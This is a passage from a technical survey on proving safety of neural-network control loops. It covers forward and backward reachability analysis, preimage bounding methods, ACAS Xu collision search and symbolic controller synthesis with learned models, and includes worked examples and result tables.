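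These networks are too large for star sets and include activations other than ReLU. The equations of motion are linear, so Cai and colleagues add them as a last layer and use α,β-CROWN instead. They use it to check limits rather than to compute a tight box. They first simulate runs to find which cells the states certainly reach, then move the limits outward one cell at a time until the tool proves that no state crosses them.

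Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. The one-step method could not prove any of the other cells safe, not even those where the car is almost stationary and nearly 60 m from the obstacle.

The reason is that the graph rounds states to whole cells. In the slowest row of cells, a car moves at most 1.5 cm in a step, but some states still cross into the next cell. The graph then continues from that whole cell, as if the car had advanced by up to 0.6 m. The car's deceleration is between 2.5 and 7.9 m/s², according to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the published model. At decelerations below 6 m/s², some states in the slowest row are still in that row after one step. The graph therefore has a path on which the car keeps moving forward one cell at a time until it collides. A deceleration of at least 3 m/s² stops every car in the row within two steps,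 which probably explains why the two-step method can prove some cells safe.

Cai and colleagues also tried controllers that act only 10 or 5 times per second. These controllers performed slightly worse, with up to 4% more unsafe cells found in simulations, but they leave more time between roundings. All the results for the convolutional network follow a clear pattern when sorted by the time between roundings.

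| Seconds between roundings | Control frequency and method | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 Hz, one step | 0 |
| 0.10 | 20 Hz, two steps | 384 |
| 0.10 | 10 Hz, one step | 390 |
| 0.15 | 20 Hz, three steps | 2,669 |
| 0.20 | 10 Hz, two steps | 2,892 |
| 0.20 | 5 Hz, one step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 | 10 Hz, three steps | 5,739 |
| 0.40 | 5 Hz, two steps | 5,883 |
| 0.60 | 5 Hz, three steps | 6,035 |

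Two steps at 10 Hz and one step at 5 Hz both cover 0.2 seconds and give almost the same result, although the two-step network is twice as deep. Each rounding can bring the car up to 0.6 m closer. This is like adding up to 12 m/s to its speed when rounding happens every 0.05 seconds, but only up to 1 m/s when it happens every 0.6 seconds. With three steps, 38.7% of the cells remain undecided at 20 Hz, 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz. The transformer version at 10 Hz gave similar results, with 5,707 cells proved safe and 7.8% undecided.

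Akinwande and colleagues later settled all 10,000 cells of the 20 Hz convolutional version. They followed the states from each starting cell separately for 11.9 seconds, long enough for even the fastest car to stop, without building a graph or rounding the sets out to cells. Bounding one step at a time proved 2,208 cells safe, and tuning the bounds and splitting the cells proved another 551. This suggests that rounding, rather than working one step at a time, caused much of the earlier failure. Unrolling proved only three more cells safe, and the researchers do not yet know why it helped so little. An analysis that works backward from the collision proved the remaining 3,774 safe.

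The whole computation took 1,043 GPU-hours. For the colour pictures, they used their own generator with a convolutional perception network. They settled over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours and had not yet analysed most of the rest. Attention layers, the core of a transformer, are harder to bound. In ten GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network but only 55 with an attention network of similar size.

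### When unrolling gives tighter bounds

A longer chain avoids rounding, but its extra layers can loosen the verifier's bounds or slow its queries. In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) study only the effect on the bounds, without a grid. They compare recursive analysis, which puts a box around the reachable states after every step and continues from that box, with one-shot analysis, which bounds the unrolled network directly.

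They prove that one-shot bounds are at least as tight as recursive bounds for every verifier that relaxes each layer separately and then solves the resulting optimisation problem. This class includes complete verifiers, linear programs over the ReLU triangles, and CROWN's backward substitution. In the one-shot problem, the constraints of all the layers must hold for a single run. The recursive problem constrains the intermediate state only to lie in a box. Every solution of the one-shot problem therefore satisfies the recursive problem, which may have other solutions too, so the recursive bounds can be looser but never tighter.

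The theorem does not cover forward bound propagation, which carries linear bounds from the input toward the output instead of substituting backward from the output. On an oscillator model, this method gave looser bounds for two unrolled steps than for two separate steps.

For a cart-pole model with two layers of 100 neurons, linear programs gave useful one-shot bounds for 30 steps, while the recursive boxes became far too wide within eight. The first eight steps took 161.3 seconds in one shot and 3.1 seconds recursively. On another cart-pole model, CROWN's backward substitution took only 2.2 seconds in one shot and 1.0 seconds recursively, but both kinds of bound were too loose after three steps. Chen and colleagues recommend unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow. They also show that the recursive bounds get closer to the one-shot bounds if the recursive method uses shapes with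 more sides than a box.

Their recursive method passes on the whole box, whereas a cell graph cuts it into cells and bounds each cell separately. Unrolling gives up these cuts, so it can make the result worse.

For example, in the tent network with six cells of width 1/6, the first step from the cell [1/3, 1/2] leads to [0.4, 0.6]. The graph cuts this set at 0.5, and plain linear bounds are exact on both sides, so the second step leads to [0.4, 0.6] again. In the two-step chain, the neuron that switches at 0.5 is undecided, and linear bounds with slope 0 or 1 give [0.48, 0.72]. This adds a false edge to the cell that starts at 2/3, so the proof that runs stay in the middle third fails. A slope of 0.5 fixes the proof here, but a large network has many undecided neurons.

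### Unrolling or a finer grid

The extra computation for unrolling could instead be used for smaller cells. Unrolling m steps divides the number of roundings by m. Suppose it also multiplies the total time by c. If the time per cell stays the same, an abstraction without unrolling could have c times as many cells for the same total time. With n state variables, each cell would then be narrower by a factor of c^(1/n), and each rounding smaller by the same factor. As far as rounding is concerned, unrolling is better if m is greater than c^(1/n).

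For the braking system, Cai and colleagues report computing times of 125 hours for one step and 374 hours for three steps with the convolutional networks. With the transformers, one step took 2,631 hours and three steps took 3,609. The totals combine times from machines of different speeds, so the ratios between them are approximate.

| System | State variables n | Steps m | Time factor c | c^(1/n) |
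|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, star sets | 2 | 2 | 77 | 8.8 |
| Braking, convolutional | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Braking, transformer | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Cart-pole, linear programs | 4 | 8 | 52 | 2.7 |

Unrolling is the better choice for the braking system, and would be for the cart-pole too if its analysis used a grid. For taxiing, a one-step analysis with cells almost nine times as narrow in each direction would probably have been a better use of the 3,955 hours. Unrolling with star sets takes a lot of computation because every piece from the first step can split again in the second. Unrolling becomes more attractive with more state variables, because adding the same number of cells then narrows each side of a cell less.

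*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) mixes the two kinds of step. It computes several sets one step at a time, then one set over all of those steps together, and repeats. *TTT* (2024) automates such choices within a given limit on computation. For the same error, it was 20% to 70% faster than hand-tuned schedules.

### Listing every region of the loop

The polyhedral method used for the oscillator and the pendulum avoids both kinds of error, because it neither bounds the network loosely nor rounds to cells. Vincent and Schwager applied it to a modified version of the taxiing system. They replaced the equations of motion with another trained network that has a time step of 0.2 seconds, so the whole loop became one ReLU network. Their generator has no latent variables, so it produces one picture for each state.

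The loop has 93,298 activation regions on the domain with offsets up to 5 m and heading errors up to 15°, and listing them took 44 hours. Per unit of area, the loop has about 25 times as many regions as the taxiing grid has cells. If the original network is similarly intricate, most of its cells contain many undecided neurons, and linear bounds would become exact only on a very fine grid.

Vincent and Schwager found three fixed points, two stable and one unstable, so the aircraft can settle in two different positions depending on where it starts. A reachable set that shrinks to a block of cells near the centreline would not show this. As they did for the oscillator, they computed a region of attraction for each stable point, this time over 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing. The two regions together consist of 13,805 polyhedra.

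They applied the one-step map repeatedly instead of unrolling the loop, and merged polyhedra after each step to keep their number down. An exact method has no rounding for unrolling to avoid, and unrolling increases the number of regions with every step, as it did for the oscillator. The loop also passed the homeomorphism test, so they could keep the search within connected preimages. Searching for a Lyapunov function with an established linear-programming method would have required about 400,000 variables.

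The exactness depends on each state having only one picture. If the two latent variables were restored, the regions would divide a four-dimensional space instead of a two-dimensional one, and there would probably be far more of them. A state could also have several successors, so a region of attraction would have to hold for every sequence of pictures. The grid methods allow for this variation, but their invariant sets are larger than necessary.

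## Robot and collision-avoidance loops: computing backward from a target set

A safety proof only has to consider the states that can reach the unsafe set, here called the target. Backward analysis finds them by computing the target's preimage, the set of states that move into it in one step. The preimage of that preimage contains the states that arrive in two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains a starting state, no run reaches the target within the number of steps computed. Forward analysis instead follows every starting state, including the many that never come near the target. Akinwande and colleagues used backward analysis to settle the last 3,774 cells of the braking system.

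Suppose R is the unsafe set of the tent network. A single linear bound with slope 0.5 shows that f(x) ≤ 0.6 on the whole domain, without using any cells. R begins at 2/3, so its preimage is empty and no run that starts outside R ever enters it.

### Inner and outer preimages

The preimage of M is [5/18, 13/18], or about [0.278, 0.722], which contains all of cell M and parts of L and R. Its outer approximation is therefore L, M and R, the cells from which a run could reach M. Its inner approximation is M alone, the only cell from which every run is sure to reach M. The outer approximation is needed when the target is an obstacle, and the inner one when it is a goal.

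The inner and outer approximations of the preimage of D both correspond to edges of the graph. A cell inside the inner approximation has a must transition to D, and a cell that does not intersect the outer approximation has no edge to D. Smaller cells bring the two approximations closer together. On the 30-cell grid, 14 cells overlap the preimage of M, and 12 of them lie inside it.

### Why networks have no simple inverse

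For a system without a network, forward and backward analysis often differ only by a change of variables. A network usually has no inverse, because ReLU maps every negative number to 0 and a weight matrix can map different inputs to the same output. If the domain is unbounded, the preimage of [0, 0.12] under the tent network is (−∞, 0.1] ∪ [0.9, 1], which is unbounded and disconnected.

Listing activation regions gives exact preimages, but there can be too many regions to list. The methods below instead use forward verifiers, which need a bounded set of inputs.

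### Bounding the control first

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, studied systems of the form

x′ = Ax + Bu + c, with u = π(x)

Here the network π is only the controller. The physics, given by A, B and c, is known and linear. One of their examples is the double integrator, an object with position p and speed v that the controller accelerates:

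p′ = p + v + 0.5u

v′ = v + u

To illustrate one step backward, suppose the target is an obstacle with p between 4.5 and 5 and v between −0.25 and 0.25, and the control must lie between −1 and 1.

1. Ignore the network and find all states from which some permitted control leads to the target. Solving the equations backward gives v = v′ − u and p = p′ − v′ + 0.5u, so v lies between −1.25 and 1.25 and p between 3.75 and 5.75. This is the backreachable set. In general, finding a box around it takes two linear programs per state variable.
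2. Use CROWN to bound the controller on this box. Suppose the bounds show that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5v.
3. Find the smallest box around the states from which some control within these bounds leads to the target, again with two linear programs per variable. Now v lies between −0.7 and 0.7 and p between 4.025 and 5.475.

The third step reduces the area of the box from 5 to about 2. This box becomes the target for the next step back. Requiring every control within the bounds to lead to the target would instead give an inner approximation, which Everett and colleagues had computed a year earlier.

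Repeated boxing causes the wrapping effect, as in forward analysis. Rober and colleagues therefore added a second pass, whose linear programs require a state to pass through all the later boxes and obey the controller's bounds at every step. For a controller with two layers of five neurons, this cut the error at the last step from 21.96 to 2.74 and raised the time from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds. The error is the excess area relative to the smallest box around the true preimage, so 21.96 means a box with about 23 times that area.

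The extended version, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, also tried imposing the constraints of all steps during the first pass. It repeated the measurements with faster software:

| Method | Error at the last step | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 24.5 | 0.86 |
| All steps together, in one pass | 4.68 | 0.84 |
| One step at a time, then a second pass | 2.97 | 1.43 |

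### A robot with two ways around an obstacle

In the second example, a ground robot approaches an obstacle head-on. Its controller, with two layers of ten neurons, steers it above or below the obstacle depending on where it starts. Rober and colleagues first tried a forward analysis that encloses the reachable positions in one convex set per step. This analysis took 0.5 seconds but could not prove the robot safe, because a convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them. The backward analysis took 2.35 seconds and proved the robot safe for nine steps.

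Splitting the starting set would help the forward analysis only if the cut followed the controller's decision boundary exactly. Since a ReLU controller is continuous, the true set of reachable positions stays connected and bends around the obstacle. A graph with small cells could represent this shape, but it would need edges for every cell along both routes.

Backward sets can also reveal faults outside the starting set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* describes a version of the robot whose controller outputs a speed and a heading between 0 and 2π. To the right of the obstacle, the robot should drive right, with a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Because the network is continuous, somewhere between the two it outputs π and sends the robot left into the obstacle. The backward sets extended to the right and revealed this strip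 of dangerous states. The safety proof still succeeded because the starting set was on the left. With headings from −π to π, the strip would have been on the left and reached the starting set.

This robot's motion is nonlinear, so the analysis encloses it between piecewise-linear bounds. It then uses mixed-integer programming, which treats the ReLU controller exactly.

### Splitting the target and its predecessors

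Linear bounds on the controller are loose over a large backreachable set, so it helps to split the set and bound the controller on each piece. The extended version uses simulated states that reach the target to choose the splits. It repeatedly splits the piece farthest from these states, because that piece could enlarge the final box the most. As with the handwriting cells, the simulated states affect only where the splits go.

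For a quadrotor with six state variables, cutting each variable's range into five gave 15,625 pieces, and the analysis took 3,796 seconds. Two software improvements reduced this to 1,365 seconds, and guided cuts then reduced it to 28 seconds. The first backward box lay entirely inside the target, so no state outside the target can enter the target, in one step or in many.

*A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) explains why cutting the backreachable set into more pieces eventually stops helping. To compute the second box back, the linear programs follow each state through the first box. They need one pair of linear controller bounds that holds over that whole box, so they cannot use the tighter bounds found for its pieces. Rotated boxes fit the preimages better but reached a similar limit.

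The alternative is to split the target into pieces. Each piece then has its own series of smaller boxes, and the controller's bounds stay tighter at every step. Used alone, this method performed worst, because even a tiny target has a large backreachable set. In the example above, a single-state target would still have a backreachable box 1 unit wide in position and 2 in speed.

Cutting both the target set and the backreachable set worked best. With the backreachable set cut into 144 pieces and the target left whole, the error for the double integrator had stopped falling. Cutting the target into 16 pieces, with nine backreachable pieces for each, requires the same number of linear programs and brought the error close to zero. In general, cutting both sets gave almost ten times less error than cutting either one alone for the same computation time. A cell graph cuts both automatically, since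 every cell is a possible source and a possible target, but it rounds to whole cells at every step.

### Carrying the target back through the layers

The method so far bounds the controller without using the constraint that the next state must lie in the target. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) use this constraint inside the network in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*. We can illustrate their algorithm, INVPROP, by using it on the tent network to find the left end of the preimage of M.

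The task is to find a lower bound on x over all states with f(x) ≥ 1/3. For any such state and any number γ ≥ 0, the product γ(1/3 − f(x)) is at most zero, so

x ≥ x + γ(1/3 − f(x))

Linear bounds with slope 0 give f(x) ≤ 1.2x. Substituting this yields

x ≥ x + γ/3 − 1.2γx

With γ = 5/6, the x terms on the right cancel and leave x ≥ 5/18, which is the exact left end. The same calculation with slope 1 gives the right end, 13/18. In larger networks, gradient ascent chooses the slopes and γ and can again stop early.

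The new limits on x also narrow the input range of the neuron q from [−1/2, 1/2] to [−2/9, 2/9], so its triangle shrinks. In a deep network, a tighter range in one layer can tighten the ranges both before and after it, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly. For ten steps of the double integrator, this reduced the volume of the outer approximation by a factor of about 10,000.

Kotha and colleagues write the physics and the controller as one ReLU network and chain copies of it for several steps. They compared INVPROP with the two-pass linear programs:

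| System and method | Size of the outer approximation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, linear programs with splitting | 4,021 times the true volume | 42.9 |
| Double integrator, INVPROP without splitting | 1.46 times the true volume | 17.9 |
| Quadrotor, linear programs without splitting | 64 | 11.8 |
| Quadrotor, linear programs with 15,625 pieces | 0.064 | 662.2 |
| Quadrotor, INVPROP without splitting | 0.0000249 | 213.8 |

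The quadrotor sizes are volumes in the three position coordinates. INVPROP does not need a linear-programming solver and can run on a GPU, so hardware may account for some of the difference in speed.

A single outer approximation from INVPROP is convex, which limits its precision when the preimage is not convex. In another test, the target was the set of outputs for which a classifier treats its input as familiar. An exact solver with 40 bounding lines took 1,562 seconds and gave a set 1.47 times the size of the true preimage. INVPROP took 3.8 seconds and gave a ratio of 4.39, but splitting the input space into four quadrants reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds. If INVPROP tightens every layer, its computation grows with the square of the network's depth, so long chains of steps take a lot of computation. α,β-CROWN now includes the algorithm.

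### States that surely reach the target

For an inner approximation, the linear bounds have to prove that a state reaches the target. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) writes the target as a list of conditions gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 on the network's output and computes a linear lower bound for each gᵢ. The states where every lower bound is at least 0 are guaranteed to meet the conditions, and they form a polytope inside the preimage.

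On the whole domain of the tent network, the linear lower bound is f(x) ≥ 0. This bound does not prove f(x) ≥ 1/3 for any state, so the inner approximation of the preimage of M is empty. Splitting at 0.5 makes the bounds exact and gives the whole preimage. The outer approximation would also help in this example. Over the box [5/18, 13/18], the range of q is narrow enough for the lower bound to be exactly 1/3, so every state in the box is guaranteed to move to M.

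Zhang and colleagues choose the slopes to make the polytope as large as possible, and these may differ from the slopes that give the best minimum over the whole region. They then split the region where sampling suggests that the polytope misses the most volume, cutting along either an input variable or the switching point of a neuron. The result is a union of polytopes that do not overlap. Sampling guides the search and estimates the coverage, while the linear bounds prove that each polytope is valid.

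They tested the method on collision-avoidance networks with 21 neurons. An exact method took 6,363 seconds and produced 131 polytopes, whereas theirs took 11.3 seconds and covered about 91% of the preimage with 12 polytopes. On larger controllers, their method took longer and covered less. For a lunar lander controller with two layers of 64 neurons, 159 polytopes covered 75% in 135 seconds. For the largest controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, 1,002 polytopes covered 58% in 21 minutes. These preimages contain the states for which the controller chooses a particular action, so they do not yet account for how the system then moves.

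When a property fails for some states, an inner approximation can also show where it holds. For one cart-pole query, α,β-CROWN returned only that the property failed somewhere in the region. The inner approximation consisted of two polytopes that covered about 95% of the states where the property holds.

*PREMAP* (2024) computes both inner and outer approximations in one framework. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) learns regions from samples with a method inspired by random forests. It handles tasks to which exact and provable methods do not scale, but it guarantees only with high confidence that few states in a region are wrong. Such a region therefore cannot prove a must transition, which allows no exceptions.

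### Collision avoidance on a rounded state space

ACAS Xu warns an unmanned aircraft about an intruder and advises it to turn. Most studies of its networks check one output at a time, which does not show whether the aircraft avoid each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole loop backward from a collision.

Every second, the system advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and checked for this once per second.

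They also put a rounding step in front of the networks. This step rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so each network gives a single advisory for all states in a grid cell. Finding this advisory takes one run of the network, so the analysis needs no verifier and works for networks of any size or type. For a fixed advisory, the motion over one second is linear and invertible, which makes exact preimages easy to compute.

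With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°, the collision states divide into 1,267,200 parts:

- 4 positions
- 11 speeds of the aircraft and 12 of the intruder
- 240 headings
- 5 previous advisories
- 2 cases for whether the vertical separation is changing

From each part, the algorithm goes back one second and finds the grid cells that the earlier states overlap. It runs the networks on these cells, keeps the cells where the networks produce the required advisory, and repeats. A branch ends when no earlier states remain. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, it has found a path to a collision.

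It usually found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting state on the original system, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system steered it back in. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. This failure resembles the ground robot's heading fault.

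Random simulation rarely found such cases. Simulating 1.5 million encounters produced an average of 17 collisions when vertical separation stayed constant and 0.07 when it changed. In 150 million encounters with changing separation, no aircraft faster than 343 feet per second collided, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

The search also proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It used 3.7 million parts on a finer grid and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof covers only the system with rounding. Without rounding, the networks may give several advisories within one grid cell. To cover the original networks, a verifier would have to find every advisory possible in each cell, and the search would have to follow them all. An operator could instead fly the system with the rounding step included, though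 this would reduce performance somewhat.

An earlier forward analysis of a similar system, with smaller networks and fixed speeds, used a graph of 74 million cells and took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran checked 38,400 parts in 60.6 seconds, or at most 2.2 processor-hours. The results are not equivalent, because the forward analysis enclosed the networks' outputs and its method can also allow for sensor errors and delayed turns.

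### When the physics is also a network

In these control studies, the network is the controller and the physics is known. The linear-programming method relies on the known physics in its first step, which finds the states from which some control leads to the target. If a learned model x′ = f(x, u) replaces the equations, even this step requires computing a network's preimage. The exact backward steps for ACAS Xu similarly rely on the motion being linear and invertible.

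INVPROP needs the least change because it already treats the physics and the controller as a single network. Its input box can start as the model's whole domain, which the target constraint then narrows. The drawbacks are that the combined network is deeper and that a wide initial box may leave the activation states of many neurons undetermined.

Models that predict a small change of state allow a backreachable box to be computed without linear programs. If xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 · NN(xₜ, uₜ) and a verifier has proved that each output of NN lies between −1 and 1 throughout the domain, the previous state is within 0.1 of the next one in every coordinate, so widening the target by 0.1 on each side gives a valid box.

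Computing backward with a learned model requires the same two precautions as building the forward graph. First, the unsafe set must include everything outside the training domain, as the "out" node does, or the search will miss runs that leave the domain and return. Second, for the result to hold for the real system, each backward step must enlarge an obstacle's target set, or shrink a goal's, by the model's error bound.

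Outer preimages can also save work when building a finite abstraction. One can first bound the preimage of each bad cell, run the verifier only on the cells that overlap this bound, and then repeat the process from each cell found to have an edge to the bad cell. With three state variables, cells of width 0.05 and the model above, the states that could enter a given cell lie in a box five cells wide along each axis. The verifier therefore checks at most 125 cells for that target, regardless of the size of the grid.

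## Learned models in controller synthesis tools

Most of the analyses so far checked an existing controller, whereas a synthesis tool searches for a new one. The user supplies a model and a task, and the tool returns a controller that provably completes the task from at least some starting states. SCOTS and ROCS are well-known examples. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a more recent one, Dionysos.

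These tools work in three stages, which *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) calls abstraction, synthesis and refinement. In the abstraction stage, the tool divides the state space into cells, chooses a finite set of control inputs, and computes an enclosure E(C, u) for every cell C and input u. This gives a graph whose edges are labeled with inputs. The synthesis stage treats the graph as a game in which, at each step, the controller picks an input and an opponent picks any successor the graph allows for that input. A strategy that wins against every opponent therefore works whichever successor occurs. The refinement stage turns the strategy into a lookup table from cells to inputs. The noisy car model used the same kind of game, with probability intervals on the edges.

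### Two games on six cells

Adding an input to the tent network gives a small example:

x′ = f(x) + u, where u is 0 or 0.2

We cut the domain into six cells of width 1/6, numbered from left to right, so that cells 3 and 4 together make up M. With exact enclosures, the graph has these edges:

| Cell | Successors with u = 0 | Successors with u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
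| 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the task is to stay out of cell 2 forever. The computation starts with S₀, which contains every cell except 2, and repeats one rule:

Sₖ₊₁ = the cells of Sₖ that have an input whose successors all lie in Sₖ

The first round removes cells 1 and 6, because both inputs might lead from them to cell 2. The second round removes nothing, so the computation ends with cells 3, 4 and 5. The controller may use either input in cells 3 and 4 but must use 0.2 in cell 5.

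For a task that requires reaching a goal, the computation starts with the goal cells W₀ and adds to them:

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ together with the cells that have an input whose successors all lie in Wₖ

If the goal is M, the first round adds cells 2 and 5, from which u = 0.2 leads straight into M. The second round adds cells 1 and 6, from which u = 0.2 leads to cells 2 and 3. The controller therefore reaches M from every cell within two steps, even from the fixed point at 0, which a run never leaves without the input. For each cell, the table has to store the input from the round that added it. In cell 2, for example, u = 0 also leads only to winning cells, but the graph then allows a path that stays in cell 2 forever.

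### A controller that sees only the cell

The lookup table receives the current cell, not the exact state, so one input has to suit every state in the cell. Older theories of abstraction did not ensure this. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give an example with two states in one cell. Input 1 moves the first state out of the cell and leaves the second where it is, while input 0 does the opposite. Each state has an input that moves it out, which is enough for an alternating simulation relation, the usual condition at the time. But a controller that receives only the cell cannot determine which input to use.

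Their solution, the feedback refinement relation, sets two conditions for every state x in a cell C:

- the system permits at x every input that the graph offers in C
- for each of these inputs, the graph has an edge from C to every cell that contains a possible successor of x

The controller then needs only the table and a quantizer, which reports the current cell. Reissig and colleagues prove that this design works for every controller found on the graph if and only if the relation holds. With the older relations, the controller could contain the whole graph, which may have billions of transitions. The new relation also allows overlapping cells, which helps with measurement errors. If a sensor might report either of two cells for the same state, the graph needs edges to both.

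An enclosure E(C, u) covers all of C under one fixed input, so the usual edge rule satisfies the second condition. For non-overlapping cells, *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) writes the relation as a map from states to cells, like the map q in the soundness proof. *CSymPlan* (2026) uses the relation to plan movements for robot arms with many joints.

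### Bounding a network for every cell and input

SCOTS and ROCS require a formula for the dynamics. SCOTS also requires a growth bound, which limits, for each coordinate, how far apart two nearby states can be after one step. There are three common ways to compute the enclosures when the model is a neural network.

The simplest method uses a global Lipschitz constant, as in the hand example, and needs one evaluation per cell and input. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) build their graphs this way in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*. With several state variables, the box is as wide in every coordinate as in the one that needs the most width. For the map (1.2x, 0.1y) and square cells, it is 12 times too wide in the second coordinate.

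Another option is to evaluate the network in interval arithmetic. As Zou (2023) explains in *Abstraction-based Control Synthesis of Unknown Systems Using Neural Network Approximations*, ROCS does this for ordinary formulas by replacing each operation with its interval version. Doing the same for a network's operations is called interval propagation.

The third way is to call a network verifier for each cell and input. Each query fixes u at one value, so only the state varies and fewer neurons are undecided. This usually gives the tightest enclosures but requires the most computation. A grid of 700,000 cells with 49 inputs, about the size of Zou's larger experiment, needs 34 million queries.

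Tightness can decide the whole game. For the task of staying out of cell 2, the methods give these results:

| Enclosures | Cells from which the controller wins |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds from a verifier | 3, 4, 5 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant, 1.2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Interval propagation | none |
| Lipschitz constant from the sizes of the weights, 3.6 | none |

With interval propagation, the enclosure of cell 5 is [0, 0.6] for u = 0 and [0.2, 0.8] for u = 0.2. Both overlap cell 2, so cell 5 loses in the first round. Cell 4 then loses because its only remaining input might lead to cell 5, and cell 3 loses because both its inputs might lead to cell 4. An input wins only if all its successors win, so a single spurious transition can rule it out, and the loss can spread to other cells. For the task of reaching M, the controller still wins from every cell with interval propagation, but the guaranteed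 time from cell 5 rises from one step to three.

### When the tool finds no controller

A tool can fail to find a controller even if every edge is real. Suppose the task is to stay out of cell 4, which covers the states from 1/2 up to 2/3. On the six-cell graph, the first round removes cell 3, the second removes cells 2 and 5, and the third removes cells 1 and 6, so the tool finds no controller for any cell.

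But a simple controller succeeds from every state outside cell 4. It uses u = 0.2 for states from 0.4 up to 0.5, and u = 0 everywhere else. States below 0.4 move to states below 0.48, states from 0.4 up to 0.5 jump over the obstacle to at least 0.68, and states beyond the obstacle move to 0.4 or less. The tool does not find this controller because the controller needs two different inputs within cell 3. The 30-cell grid has a cell border at 0.4, and on that grid the game is won from all 25 cells outside the obstacle.

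A result of "no controller found" therefore doesn't show whether one exists. To prove that none exists, we can solve the game again, letting the controller choose the successor as well as the input. If the controller still loses, no controller can succeed with these inputs. In the example, the controller wins everywhere outside the obstacle, so the result for the six cells is "undecided".

Tabbara and colleagues give each state a value that is positive if some controller can safely bring the system from that state to the target, and compute a lower and an upper bound on this value for every cell. A positive lower bound proves that a controller exists, and an upper bound of zero or less proves that none does. The algorithm then splits only the undecided cells. The upper bound requires a finite set of permitted inputs, because otherwise an input between the listed ones might succeed. They tested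 the method on systems with up to five state variables.

ROCS computes only the cells from which it can guarantee success. But under certain conditions, it is proven to find a controller on a fine enough grid whenever one exists that could also tolerate a small extra disturbance.

### A car learned from samples

Zou used ROCS with a model learned entirely from data. The system is a simulated car on a 10 × 10 field. Its state is its position and heading, and its inputs are speed and steering angle. The car must visit three areas in order, then return to the first without passing through the second, and avoid four obstacles throughout. ROCS solves the game for this temporal-logic task on pairs of a cell and a task stage, as in the noisy car model.

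Zou generated 5 million training points from the car's equations, which the synthesis treated as unknown. Each state variable has its own network, with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons, that predicts its value 0.03 seconds ahead. The car moves less than 0.04 units in that time, far less than the width of a cell. As with the mountain car, such short steps create self-loops, and Zou notes that these can leave the tool with no winning cells. Predicting further ahead with the same accuracy would have required deeper networks, but the solver that computed the Lipschitz constants could handle only shallow ones. Zou therefore applied the networks several times in a row for each step of the graph.

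| | Without an error bound | With an error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cell width | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time step, in seconds | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Network passes per step | 10 | 5 |
| Total cells, approximately | 90,000 | 700,000 |
| Winning cells, car's equations | 74,994 | 597,066 |
| Winning cells, networks | 75,607 | 597,853 |

The totals are calculated from the cell widths and a heading range of −3.5 to 3.5, which is inferred from the published starting states. Zou gives no computing times. In each experiment, a simulated run with the network-based controller completed the task.

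### How the error bound is obtained

The guarantee for the car depends on ε, a bound on the difference between the car and the network after one pass. Zou derives it from the nearest training or test sample. Let δ be the largest distance from any state and input to the nearest sample, and m the largest error at a sample. Let A and B be the Lipschitz constants of the car's motion and of the network. Between the sample and the point of interest, the car's output changes by at most Aδ and the network's by at most Bδ, so

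ε = Aδ + m + Bδ

For the first position coordinate, Zou uses A = 10.66, B = 1.58, δ = 0.0005 and m = 0.0011, which gives ε = 0.0072. The bounds for the other two variables are 0.0078 and 0.0034.

The formula is valid if A is known, but δ cannot be as small as 0.0005. The samples lie in a five-dimensional space (three state dimensions and two inputs). For every point to be within δ of a sample, balls of radius δ around the samples must cover the space. Comparing volumes shows that δ is at least 0.16 with about 5 million samples, and that a δ of 0.0005 would take more than 10¹⁹ samples. With δ = 0.16, ε is almost 2, or about 19 cell widths. Part of this excess is avoidable, because Zou multiplies A by the size of the state, which the standard inequality does not require. But even with a more accurate value of about 1.1 for A, ε is still around 0.4, or four cell widths.

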